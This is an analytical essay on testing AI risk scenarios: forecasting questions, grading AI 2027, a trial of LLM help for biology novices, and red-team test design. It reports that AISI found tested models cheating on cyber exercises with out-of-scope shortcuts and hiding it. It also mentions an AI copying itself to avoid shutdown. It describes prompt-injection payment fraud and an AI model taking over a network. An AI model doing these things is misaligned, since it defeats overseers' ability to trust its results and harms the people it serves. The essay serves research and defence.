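Suppose an official thinks there is a 1% chance that AI agents will cause a national blackout by 2035. She can ask about one of two possible events in 2027. The first is that agents get into a power company's control system, which she considers 10% likely and which would raise her blackout estimate to 5.5%. The second is that agents cut power to a whole city, which she considers only 0.1% likely but which would raise her estimate to 50%.

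Her probabilities also determine what she should believe if the event doesn't happen. For the control system, the risk falls to (0.01 − 0.1 × 0.055)/0.9, or 0.5%.

| | Agents enter a control system | Agents cut off a city |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the event | 10% | 0.1% |
| Blackout risk if it happens | 5.5% | 50% |
| Blackout risk if it doesn't | 0.5% | 0.95% |
| Divergence after a yes | 0.0498 | 1.614 |
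| Divergence after a no | 0.0015 | 0.00001 |
| Value of information | 0.0064 | 0.0016 |
| Percentage of maximum (H = 0.056) | 11.4% | 2.9% |

The control system question is about four times as useful to her as the city question. She would learn 32 times as much from a yes about the city as from a yes about the control system, but a yes about the city is 100 times less likely. She will almost certainly get a no about the city, which will hardly change her estimate, whereas even a no about the control system would halve it.

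Poor resolution criteria reduce this value. Suppose half of all power companies would keep a break-in secret, regardless of the wider risk. The chance of a confirmed break-in is then 5%, and a "no" lowers the official's estimate only to about 0.76%, because the company might have kept a break-in quiet. The question's value drops from 11.4% to about 5% of the maximum.

### Nine times as informative

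Rating all 75 questions properly would have taken too long, so eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these forecasts, along with rankings from colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shortlist. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes per question on the main survey. Altogether they rated 13 of the new questions and ten popular ones from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets, although one forecaster missed the follow-up survey that covered most of the popular questions.

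Among questions that close by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among questions that close between 2050 and 2070, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

The highest-scoring question, at 6.34% of the maximum, asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response would be ineffectual. The question about frozen assets and lost votes scored 3.55%. The highest-scoring popular question, on whether OpenAI would announce that it had solved the main problems of aligning superintelligent AI, scored 0.28%, and another, about language models playing chess, scored 0.00%. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, because their users choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to learn about extinction.

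Eight raters are also very few, and different people would probably have produced a different ranking. The question about frozen assets owed much of its score to one person's strong opinion, and for every question at least one rater would have learned little or nothing from the answer. As a check, the researchers had picked one question, about AI systems making purchases on their own, at random from the bottom half of the first round. The superforecasters rated it close to worthless, but a separate group of 11 experts ranked it second among the questions for 2030.

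The method also takes a lot of work. McCaslin and colleagues suggest saving it for important, well-funded topics and writing only one or two questions per interview. For a manufacturer with one payments agent, an afternoon spent applying the formula with a few colleagues would be enough.

The most serious limitation is that value of information measures how much people expect to change their minds, and they can be wrong about what should change them. A forecaster who wrongly believes that chess predicts catastrophe would give the chess question a high score. There is also little evidence that people are good at conditional forecasts. Some raters initially committed the conjunction fallacy, rating c and U together as more likely than U alone. The researchers suggest surveying forecasters again after the 2030 questions close, to see whether they changed their minds as much as they predicted.

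### What the two camps would learn by 2030

An informative question might also help people who disagree about AI risk to agree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this with 22 people in April and May 2023, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 11 concerned participants were all experts in relevant fields, and the 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks, the two groups read, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030.

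At the start, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100, while the median sceptic gave 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap.

The table shows five of the questions. The numbers are medians of separate answers, so they don't fit together exactly as one person's would.

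| By 2030, will... | Chance of yes: concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's risk: if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| testers find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown? | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk? | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| superforecasters change their minds about the risk? | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
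| major powers declare war? | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| the government require tests before an AI model's release? | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The two camps disagreed sharply about the last question, but its answer wouldn't change the median estimate on either side, so it was useless for settling their dispute. Writers can easily mistake a question that people disagree about for one that would resolve their disagreement.

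The best question for narrowing the gap was the first, about a finding by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or by a similar group. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but said a real demonstration would shift their views. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years passed without one. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

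Two of the questions are about whether other people will change their minds. These were among the most informative, presumably because participants expected their peers to change their minds only in response to good evidence. But they don't help anyone design a test, because they don't specify what that evidence would be.

The questions may have explained so little for several reasons. 2030 is early in a forecast that runs to 2100. The sceptics' estimates also started too low to be expected to rise far. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. Perhaps the participants also missed the best questions. And no question about the next few years will settle when AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future, for which the sceptics' median date was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

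The largest "what if" about AI is unlikely to be settled soon, but this matters less for decisions than it seems to. One sceptic wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying warranted the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high. The narrower scenarios in earlier sections, such as an agent paying a fraudster, also don't depend on what happens in 2450.

### A story written to be graded

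Another approach is to write one detailed story containing dated predictions, then grade each prediction as its date passes. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, did this with *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In the story, AI systems fully automate coding and then develop into superintelligence during 2027.

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each numerical prediction, it compared the real pace of change with the pace in the scenario. If the scenario had a change taking six months and it took twelve, the real pace would be 50% of the predicted one. Overall, the measured quantities changed at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the predictions without numbers were on track.

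Some predictions were easy to grade because they gave numbers. The story predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual score was 74.5%, which is 10.5 percentage points lower. The story also predicted that OpenAI's yearly revenue would be $18 billion, slightly below the actual figure of about $20 billion. Vague predictions would not have shown where the story was wrong.

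The overall grade is less reliable. The group sorted 15 predictions into categories and averaged the category scores, because seven of the 15 were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated. Averaging all 15 directly would have given 75%, and taking their median would have given 84%. The group's reason is sensible, but the grade would be more convincing if the group had chosen the method before seeing the results.

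Another grade depended on which line counted as the prediction. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, was 1.04 times as fast as a central forecast from the group's 2025 model. It was 0.66 times as fast as the line in a graph the group had originally published, which contained an error.

The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was harder still, because AI Futures Project had overestimated the starting point. In a reply to readers, the group explained that it wrote the story before METR published its trial of coding tools, in which programmers took longer when they could use AI. Much of the poor grade therefore reflects a changed view of early 2025 rather than slow progress afterwards. A writer can avoid this problem by stating the starting value and how to measure it, along with the predicted value.

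Predictions in words left more room for argument. The story predicted that extreme incidents, such as a chatbot telling a user to die, would no longer happen in real use, and a footnote excluded behaviour that users had prompted. The group calls the later "MechaHitler" episode a potential counterexample, though users had prompted part of it. The footnote was an attempt at resolution criteria, but it had no rule for incidents that users had only partly prompted.

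Others have made grading less arbitrary. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions and grades them in public a year later. Of 69 so far, it counts 33 as hits, 23 as misses and 13 as partly right. It publishes two success rates, 48% with no credit for partial hits and 57% with half credit. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades an essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Critics can then argue about that evidence before anyone knows which side it will favour.

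The AI Futures Project also used its result to revise its forecast. At 65% of the original pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing and staff. But good grades for the 2025 predictions are weak evidence for the later parts of the story. OpenAI's revenue could match the prediction exactly whether or not AI systems ever escape human control. Graders should give more weight to early predictions that would probably have failed if the rest of the story were wrong.

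### Several questions about one worry

Several questions together can cover more of a worry than one can. The Metaculus workshop started with four scenarios for 2030, asked experts what would push the world towards each, and wrote questions about the twenty or so most important of these indicators. Only about 20 people attended, an average of five or six forecast each question, and the organisers warned against treating the results as authoritative.

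Clusters are most useful when the questions have different weaknesses. The question about break-ins will wrongly resolve to no if companies don't disclose them. A second question could be whether, by 30 September 2027, at least three of five named developers will have published the number of test runs in which an agent reached a forbidden machine. A no on the first question is somewhat reassuring if the second resolves to yes and the published numbers are low. If both resolve to no, the absence of known break-ins may only mean that companies aren't reporting them.

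Adding up the value of each question in a cluster doesn't give the value of the cluster, because the answers overlap. In the blackout example, break-ins at power companies account for 0.55 points of a one-point risk. If a second event also accounted for 0.55 points, the two would have to occur together some of the time, because otherwise they would account for 1.1 points, more than the whole risk. Someone who had learned about the first event would then already know part of what they could learn from the second.

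To measure this overlap, McCaslin and colleagues asked their superforecasters about four questions together. Four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, and forecasters have to estimate both how likely each combination is and the risk of extinction if it happens. Ten questions would have 1,024 combinations. In the study of the two camps, the Forecasting Research Institute didn't ask how the answers were related, so nobody knows how far the camps would move if several surprising things happened at once. Three or four questions is probably the practical limit for a cluster if people have to assess every combination.

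### Questions written by language models

Much of this work may soon be unnecessary. McCaslin and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models could help to write and filter questions. The 2026 system by Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues already writes and settles forecasting questions at scale. It was built to supply the large numbers of questions needed to evaluate AI forecasters, whereas a safety team may want only five, provided they match the risk it is worried about.

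Scale could even make things worse for such a team. A system that must settle thousands of questions will do best with events that news sites report clearly, such as product launches and company revenues. Such questions can be informative. In the 2024 comparison, one about revenue from deep learning, the technique behind today's language models, had the third-highest score. But a safety team worried about agents escaping from tests would need questions about events that companies may not report. And if the same model writes, forecasts and settles a question, it may misread an ambiguous word the same way each time, so nobody would notice the problem.

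It is safer to have a language model look for cases that a draft question doesn't cover. For the break-in question, it could produce 50 unusual cases in a few minutes, such as a contractor's agent that gets into another contractor's laptop, and people could then decide which ones need a rule. This would speed up a tedious search and leave the choice of what to ask to the people who have the concern.

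Researchers could test whether models can do more than this by having a model and a team of people write questions from the same interview notes. Two people who hadn't seen the questions being written would then decide how each one resolves in 20 invented cases, and forecasters who didn't know who wrote each question would rate its value of information. If the model's questions did as well as the human team's on both measures, the interviews would be the main work left in making conditional trees.

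## Forecasts and a trial of AI help for novices in biology

The scenario in which a chatbot enables a novice to make a dangerous virus has been tested more than most. Since 2023, researchers have run a planning exercise, collected forecasts from dozens of experts, and watched 153 novices work in a laboratory for eight weeks. The results are hard to combine because they concern different AI models, and because a good plan or a good test score doesn't necessarily mean that a novice can finish the experiment.

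### RAND's attack planners

The planning exercise was a red-team test, in which people play the attacker. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes how RAND asked 15 teams of researchers to plan a biological attack. Each team worked from one of four invented situations, such as a doomsday cult that wanted a global catastrophe. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Four randomly chosen teams had only the internet, and the other eleven could also use one of two language models from summer 2023.

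Eight experts in biology and security then scored each plan's biology and practical organisation from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no visible flaws). The researchers combined the two scores using the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan with a 9 for organisation and a 1 for biology would therefore score 3, whereas an ordinary average would give it 5. This makes sense because an attack with hopeless biology would fail however good its organisation.

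Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a language model. They concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of the time could help with, but the study had only four teams without AI, too few to establish this. They acknowledge that differences in the teams' skills and approach probably affected the scores much more than access to AI did. Walsh (2024) argued that this exercise and another recent experiment were too limited to be conclusive and should instead guide future research.

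The exercise also couldn't show how close the models were to being useful, so it gave little warning of when they might become so. A year later, RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which took the opposite view of newer models and argued that they could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. Both could be right, since they examined different models.

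### A threshold that AI had already passed

By 2025, much of the concern was based on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. The test has 279 questions, 172 of which include images. Virologists wrote and reviewed them, and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a newer AI model, describes the test as measuring practical knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

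In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%. The researchers then asked how the estimate would change under 13 hypothetical AI results. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the troubleshooting test in early 2026.

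Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030. But the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, already had. According to METR (2026), o3 also beat 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities.

A forecaster who still believed their 1.5% figure should then have adopted it as their estimate of the risk, though it's not obvious that they should have still believed it. The same experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus, so they considered a high test score at least as alarming as millions of people being able to make influenza. Perhaps they thought that a model with such a score would also help trained biologists, or that AI that passed the test so early would soon do much more. They may also have assumed that a model that answers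 a virologist's questions well can guide a novice through the work, an assumption that only a laboratory experiment could check.

In the influenza scenario, the median forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if developers kept leading models closed and protected them against jailbreaks, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen their customers and orders. The lower forecast gives little reassurance about open-weight models, because it assumes that nobody publishes the weights of a leading model.

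### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment and reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them worked at Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to a group with ordinary internet access and 77 to a group that could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

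Participants worked alone on five tasks. The three core tasks together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus that can't reproduce by itself. Participants received a goal for each task but no teaching, so they had to work out the method and choose the materials. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

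Before the trial began, the researchers registered their main measure, the share of each group that completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the results for each task.

| Task | With language models | Internet only |
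|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant across all participants. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with language models succeeded at growing cells, against 63% of those without, which was a significant difference. This suggests a real effect, but when researchers make many comparisons, one will sometimes be significant by chance.

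The table also gives a real example of steps that tend to succeed together. If success on the three core tasks had been independent, about 2.0% of the group with language models and 1.2% of the internet group would have completed all three. The real figures were several times higher, and the internet group had the higher one. Both exceeded these estimates partly because participants could attempt to produce a virus only after they had succeeded at growing cells.

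### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so luck had a large influence on the result. Two more successes in the group with language models would have raised its success rate to 7.8% and put it ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is compatible with language models cutting a novice's chances of success to about a quarter or more than doubling them.

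The trial does rule out a very large effect. If 27% of novices could complete the core tasks with a mid-2025 model, about 21 of the 77 should have done so. Only four did, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would be about one in a million. A standard calculation from these numbers gives a true rate between about 1% and 13%. A similar calculation for the difference between the groups gives a gain from AI of at most about seven percentage points. This counts against the ten-point gain used as a warning sign in Righetti's risk model, although Righetti was considering influenza, which is harder to make than the trial's virus.

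The trial was too small to detect more modest effects. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. They calculate that, at the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had.

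After seeing the results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which gave them many more successes to work with. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the Bayesian model's assumptions are right, there is a 95% chance that the true multiple is in that range and about an 85% chance that it is above 1, so language models probably helped a little. The upper limit happens to match that of the main result, but this estimate is for a single task and the main result is for all three core tasks together.

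They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with language models completed the step. This suggests that AI helped people get started and get further, even if few of them finished. But the steps depend on each other, so 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than 21 separate experiments would be. The researchers also chose the pooled analysis after the main result was null, and there are usually many ways to pool data.

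It's hard to know whether the trial was easier or harder than a real attempt. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain any materials. But they had only eight weeks, could not ask anyone for help, and probably cared less about succeeding than an attacker would. The result also provides no direct evidence about trained biologists, who may get much more out of a language model.

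### The forecasts made before the results

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) to predict the trial's main result before they could know it.

| Median forecast | Internet only | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
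| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. The virologists know the work well, but after years of doing it they may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. This order is fairly uncertain, though, because the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

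The ranking also depends on the measure. The virologists' medians imply that language models would multiply a novice's chances by about 1.3, whereas the superforecasters' imply a doubling. If the Bayesian estimate is roughly right, the virologists overestimated novices badly but were closer on how much AI would help them, at least in relative terms. In percentage points the superforecasters still did slightly better, with a predicted gain of 8 points against the virologists' 10. (The ratio of two medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believed.)

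The forecasters also estimated the risk that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Their median was 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the 2025 study of experts, even though AI had since met the condition under which those experts had forecast a 1.5% risk. This suggests that when a condition comes true, people may not update their beliefs to match their earlier conditional forecast. It isn't proof of inconsistency, because the two studies had different participants and defined an outbreak differently.

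Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again, knowing the results of the trial. Their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by their own count only 26 of the 65 did, while 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. The change was small compared with the disagreement among forecasters. In the first survey, a quarter had put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more, a 200-fold difference. The forecasts were much closer together the second time, perhaps because the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the trial results.

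Such a small revision could be reasonable. A novice who can't make a virus in eight weeks might manage it in a year, and much of the risk comes from people who are not novices. The forecasters also estimated the outbreak risk given different results from a future trial. Their median estimate was 0.7% if 25% of participants succeeded with language models and 5% without, a fivefold uplift, and 1.3% if half of participants succeeded at the core tasks.

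These answers show which results would matter. A fivefold uplift would only about double the estimated risk, so a trial that can't detect a small uplift may still be good enough for someone who wants to know whether the risk has risen a lot. The answers also commit the forecasters in advance, making it harder for them to explain away a result they don't like.

### Good advice in unpractised hands

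Experts expected AI to reach the benchmark results later than it did, but their forecasts for the trial were too high. Adjusting all expert forecasts about AI in the same direction would therefore be a mistake. If someone had seen o3 pass the virology test years earlier than forecast and concluded that experts always underestimate AI, they would have raised the 27% forecast for the trial and made it less accurate.

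Part of the explanation is that the test measures how well a model answers an expert's question. Novices may not know what to ask, and may not notice when an answer is wrong. They may also not use all of a model's abilities. Most of the questions on the full virology test involve images, but 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded one. But more use may not have helped much, since participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

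When novices work only at a computer, AI seems to help them far more. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, tested 57 novices on biology questions and computer tasks, and those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus. The institute also reported that novices with AI can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, which is more worrying than what Hong and colleagues found. But the institute's studies were internal, so outsiders can't easily compare the two results.

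A common explanation for the gap between computer and laboratory results is tacit knowledge, the know-how people gain from practice and can't easily learn from a text. The trial gives this explanation mixed support. Growing cells was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, yet 55% of novices with only the internet managed it. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. They base this largely on their own years in laboratories, which are better evidence of what the skills are than of how quickly newcomers can learn them.

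In November 2026, in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans et al., 2026), researchers from SecureBio and RAND offered another explanation, that the models had often given bad advice. They went back to the chat transcripts and notebooks of the people who had used language models and looked at a planning step in the DNA task that can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who reached this step as having chosen correctly. The notebooks showed that only 29 had gone into their last attempt with a plan that could work, and 12 of them succeeded.

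About 41% of people with a workable plan succeeded, rather than the 21% that the original count implied. The practical work therefore looks like less of an obstacle than it first seemed. It may still be a serious one, because people who chose the right plan were perhaps more capable to begin with, and some of the others might have failed even with good advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. This is a good reason to expect more uplift from newer models, but they compared the models' advice, not what novices would do with it. Before the trial, good performance on tests also seemed a reason to expect a lot of uplift.

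### Forecasters' wider record on AI

The missed date for the virology test is part of a wider pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on three AI benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The institute's 2026 survey suggests that median forecasts are still too low. But forecasters disagree a lot, and a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of a set of hard programming problems by 2030. The median can therefore be wrong even when a substantial minority is right, and it would be useful to know whether the same people are right each time.

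The superforecasters' lead in the laboratory trial may not hold elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. That is far more questions than the laboratory trial provides, though many were unrelated to AI.

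Summaries of such surveys warrant some care. Good Judgment, a forecasting company that works with superforecasters, objected to the institute's account of when superforecasters expect AI to beat them at forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it complains that the institute's blog post left out nuance that was in the full report. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but the complaint is plausible. The blog post on the laboratory trial contains a similar slip, describing 26 people out of 65 as most forecasters.

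These results suggest using forecasts differently for different parts of a scenario. A team that needs to know when AI will pass a test should plan for an earlier date than the median forecast and run the test as soon as it can. Forecasts of what people will achieve with AI in the physical world deserve more doubt, both that they are too high and that they are too low, because there are far fewer results to learn from. One trial in which forecasters guessed too high is weak evidence that they will do so again.

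### Results that expire

The age of the trial's models complicates its use today. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. By November 2026, the models that participants used for most of the trial were well over a year old. No public trial has yet repeated the laboratory experiment with models from 2026.

In his post for METR, Righetti, who helped run the trial, writes that AI companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. A team of four worked on the trial for over a year before the laboratory work began. That work took eight weeks, during which four new leading models came out. A developer therefore couldn't run a new trial like this before each release.

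Righetti proposes running trials about every six months and using benchmarks in between. Each trial would show roughly how much practical help a model with a given benchmark score provides, which developers could use to interpret the scores of later models. The first trial cost $1.9 million. He gives a figure of $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark and estimates $0.4 million for the virology test. He thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such studies.

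Money may be even less of an obstacle now. In autumn 2026 the UK set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Part of its purpose is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Two trials a year at the cost of the first would take a small part of that budget.

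The proposal's weakness is that it relies on benchmarks to extend each trial's result until the next trial. The 2025 trial showed how badly a test score can predict practical help, and a single trial can't show how the relationship between the two changes as models improve. Better benchmarks might help a bit. In November 2026 OpenAI published a benchmark of 100 routine laboratory tasks, described in *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. It tests whether AI agents can interpret raw experimental data, including the ambiguous images that older benchmarks may leave out. But it tests an agent without a novice, so it can't show whether a beginner would follow the agent's advice correctly.

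Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of the trial would find. The median forecast for the group with language models was 7% for a trial in 2026 and 11% for one in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, which in a group of 77 people corresponds to exactly five successes. This range shows how closely the forecasters agreed, not how confident each of them was, so they may have been less sure of their answers than it suggests. They gave these forecasts before the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues, and some of them might now expect a higher number.

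A repeat could settle this. The question might be:

> Will trial results published by 30 June 2027 show that the share of novices who complete all three core tasks is at least ten percentage points higher with language models than with the internet alone? The trial must use the same tasks as in 2025, the best models available on 1 February 2027, and at least 110 novices in each group.

Suppose the rate without AI is again about 6.6%. If language models really add 15 percentage points, a trial of this size would give a yes about 85% of the time, and if they add nothing, a yes would be very unlikely. The date leaves three months for judging the samples and publishing the main result, about half as long as the first team took. This could be soon enough for a closed model, even one that has been on sale for months, because the developer can still tighten its safeguards. A developer that plans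 to publish a model's weights in March would need to wait for the answer or decide without it.

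## Turning a scenario into a red-team test

The laboratory trial took eight weeks because novices need time to learn and cells need time to grow. Testing what a model does by itself is quicker, since testers can start 300 copies in an afternoon. In a red-team test, people put a model into a version of the scenario and count how often it behaves a certain way. Most of the difficulty is in designing the test, because one extra sentence in the model's instructions can change the count from half the runs to one in twelve.

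### Designing the test

In one scenario, a fraudster emails the manufacturer new bank details for a supplier. The hazard analysis produced a question to test with 300 runs. The risk model gave a threshold of 132 wrong payments, above which having two clerks phone suppliers saves money, but the testers still have a lot to decide.

Testers start with the threat model, which describes who harms whom, with what means and by what route. In this scenario, the fraudster controls a supplier's email account, can't get into the manufacturer's computers and wants money. A tester who alters the manufacturer's order records is therefore testing a different scenario.

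The agent should have the tools and permissions it will have in real use. If the test version can't ask a person to phone the supplier, it may pay the new account because it has no other way to finish the task. The permissions should also be stated clearly. OpenAI described a cybersecurity exercise in which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed the networks that agents could attack and named several systems as off limits. AISI also gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools. This left it unclear whether the agents could attack a machine on neither list, and a sentence ruling out attacks on unlisted machines would have helped.

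The testers could then define a failure as any case where the bank's log records an instruction to pay the new account before the phone log records a call to the supplier. Under this definition, an agent can prepare the payment while it waits for the call, but it fails if it pays before the call, even if it first writes "this looks suspicious".

Testers easily forget the comparison condition. An agent that never paid anyone would get a perfect score on fraudulent emails alone, so the test also needs emails from suppliers who really have changed banks, with a phone call to confirm the change. The testers could also send the fraudulent emails to the clerks who do the job now. If the clerks pay 15% of the time and the agent pays 5% of the time, switching to the agent reduces the risk.

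The result also depends on how hard the testers try. A clumsy email may fool the agent in 2% of runs, while the best email from a week's work may fool it in 40%. The second figure is closer to what a patient criminal would achieve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September, gives a real example. Gray Swan, a company that develops red-teaming tools, tested whether instructions planted in what an agent reads could redirect it towards harm, such as an unauthorised payment. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. If the attempts were independent, the chance per attempt would be only about 0.6% for Astra and 2.1% for Sol. Reporting only the single-attempt figures would make both models look much safer against a persistent attacker than they are.

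The number of runs testers need depends on the size of the difference they want to detect. They need about 200 runs of each system for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 20% one, and about 2,300 runs of each to distinguish 1% from 2%. They also need many different emails, because 300 runs with the same email mostly show how the systems respond to that email.

Finally, before the first run, the company should write down what it will do with each result. A count near 132 would be inconclusive, so the company might decide to hire the clerks if the count is 150 or more, do without them if it is 114 or fewer, and run another 600 tests if it falls in between.

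### Ability and propensity

The payments test measures propensity, since nobody asks the agent to pay a fraudster. A test of ability instead asks a model to do the dangerous thing and gives it every chance to succeed.

In December 2026 AISI reported a test of this kind. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a fictional company's simulated computer network, with no deliberately planted way in. AISI gave three OpenAI models the goal of taking administrative control of the research systems and left them to work out how. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that it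 succeeded in all 12 attempts, which makes a success rate below about 78% unlikely under those conditions. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the results. This makes a failure in an ability test hard to interpret, because GPT-5.6 Sol may be unable to break into such a network, or it may have needed more time or help.

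A success is easier to interpret, provided the model didn't cheat. AISI reports that every model it tested for cheating in cybersecurity exercises tried to cheat by taking a shortcut that was out of scope or against the rules. The models often didn't mention this in their written reasoning and didn't reliably admit it when asked. If a model finds the answer in the testers' files, a perfect score doesn't show that it can break into anything else. Testers therefore have to check how the model got the answer as well as whether the answer is right.

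The two kinds of test call for nearly opposite choices:

| | Test of ability | Test of propensity |
|---|---|---|
| What testers ask for | The dangerous act itself | An ordinary task, with an opportunity to misbehave |
| How much they help | As much as they can | No more than real users would |
| Safeguards | Off, to find out what the model can do | Off to study the model, on to study the product |
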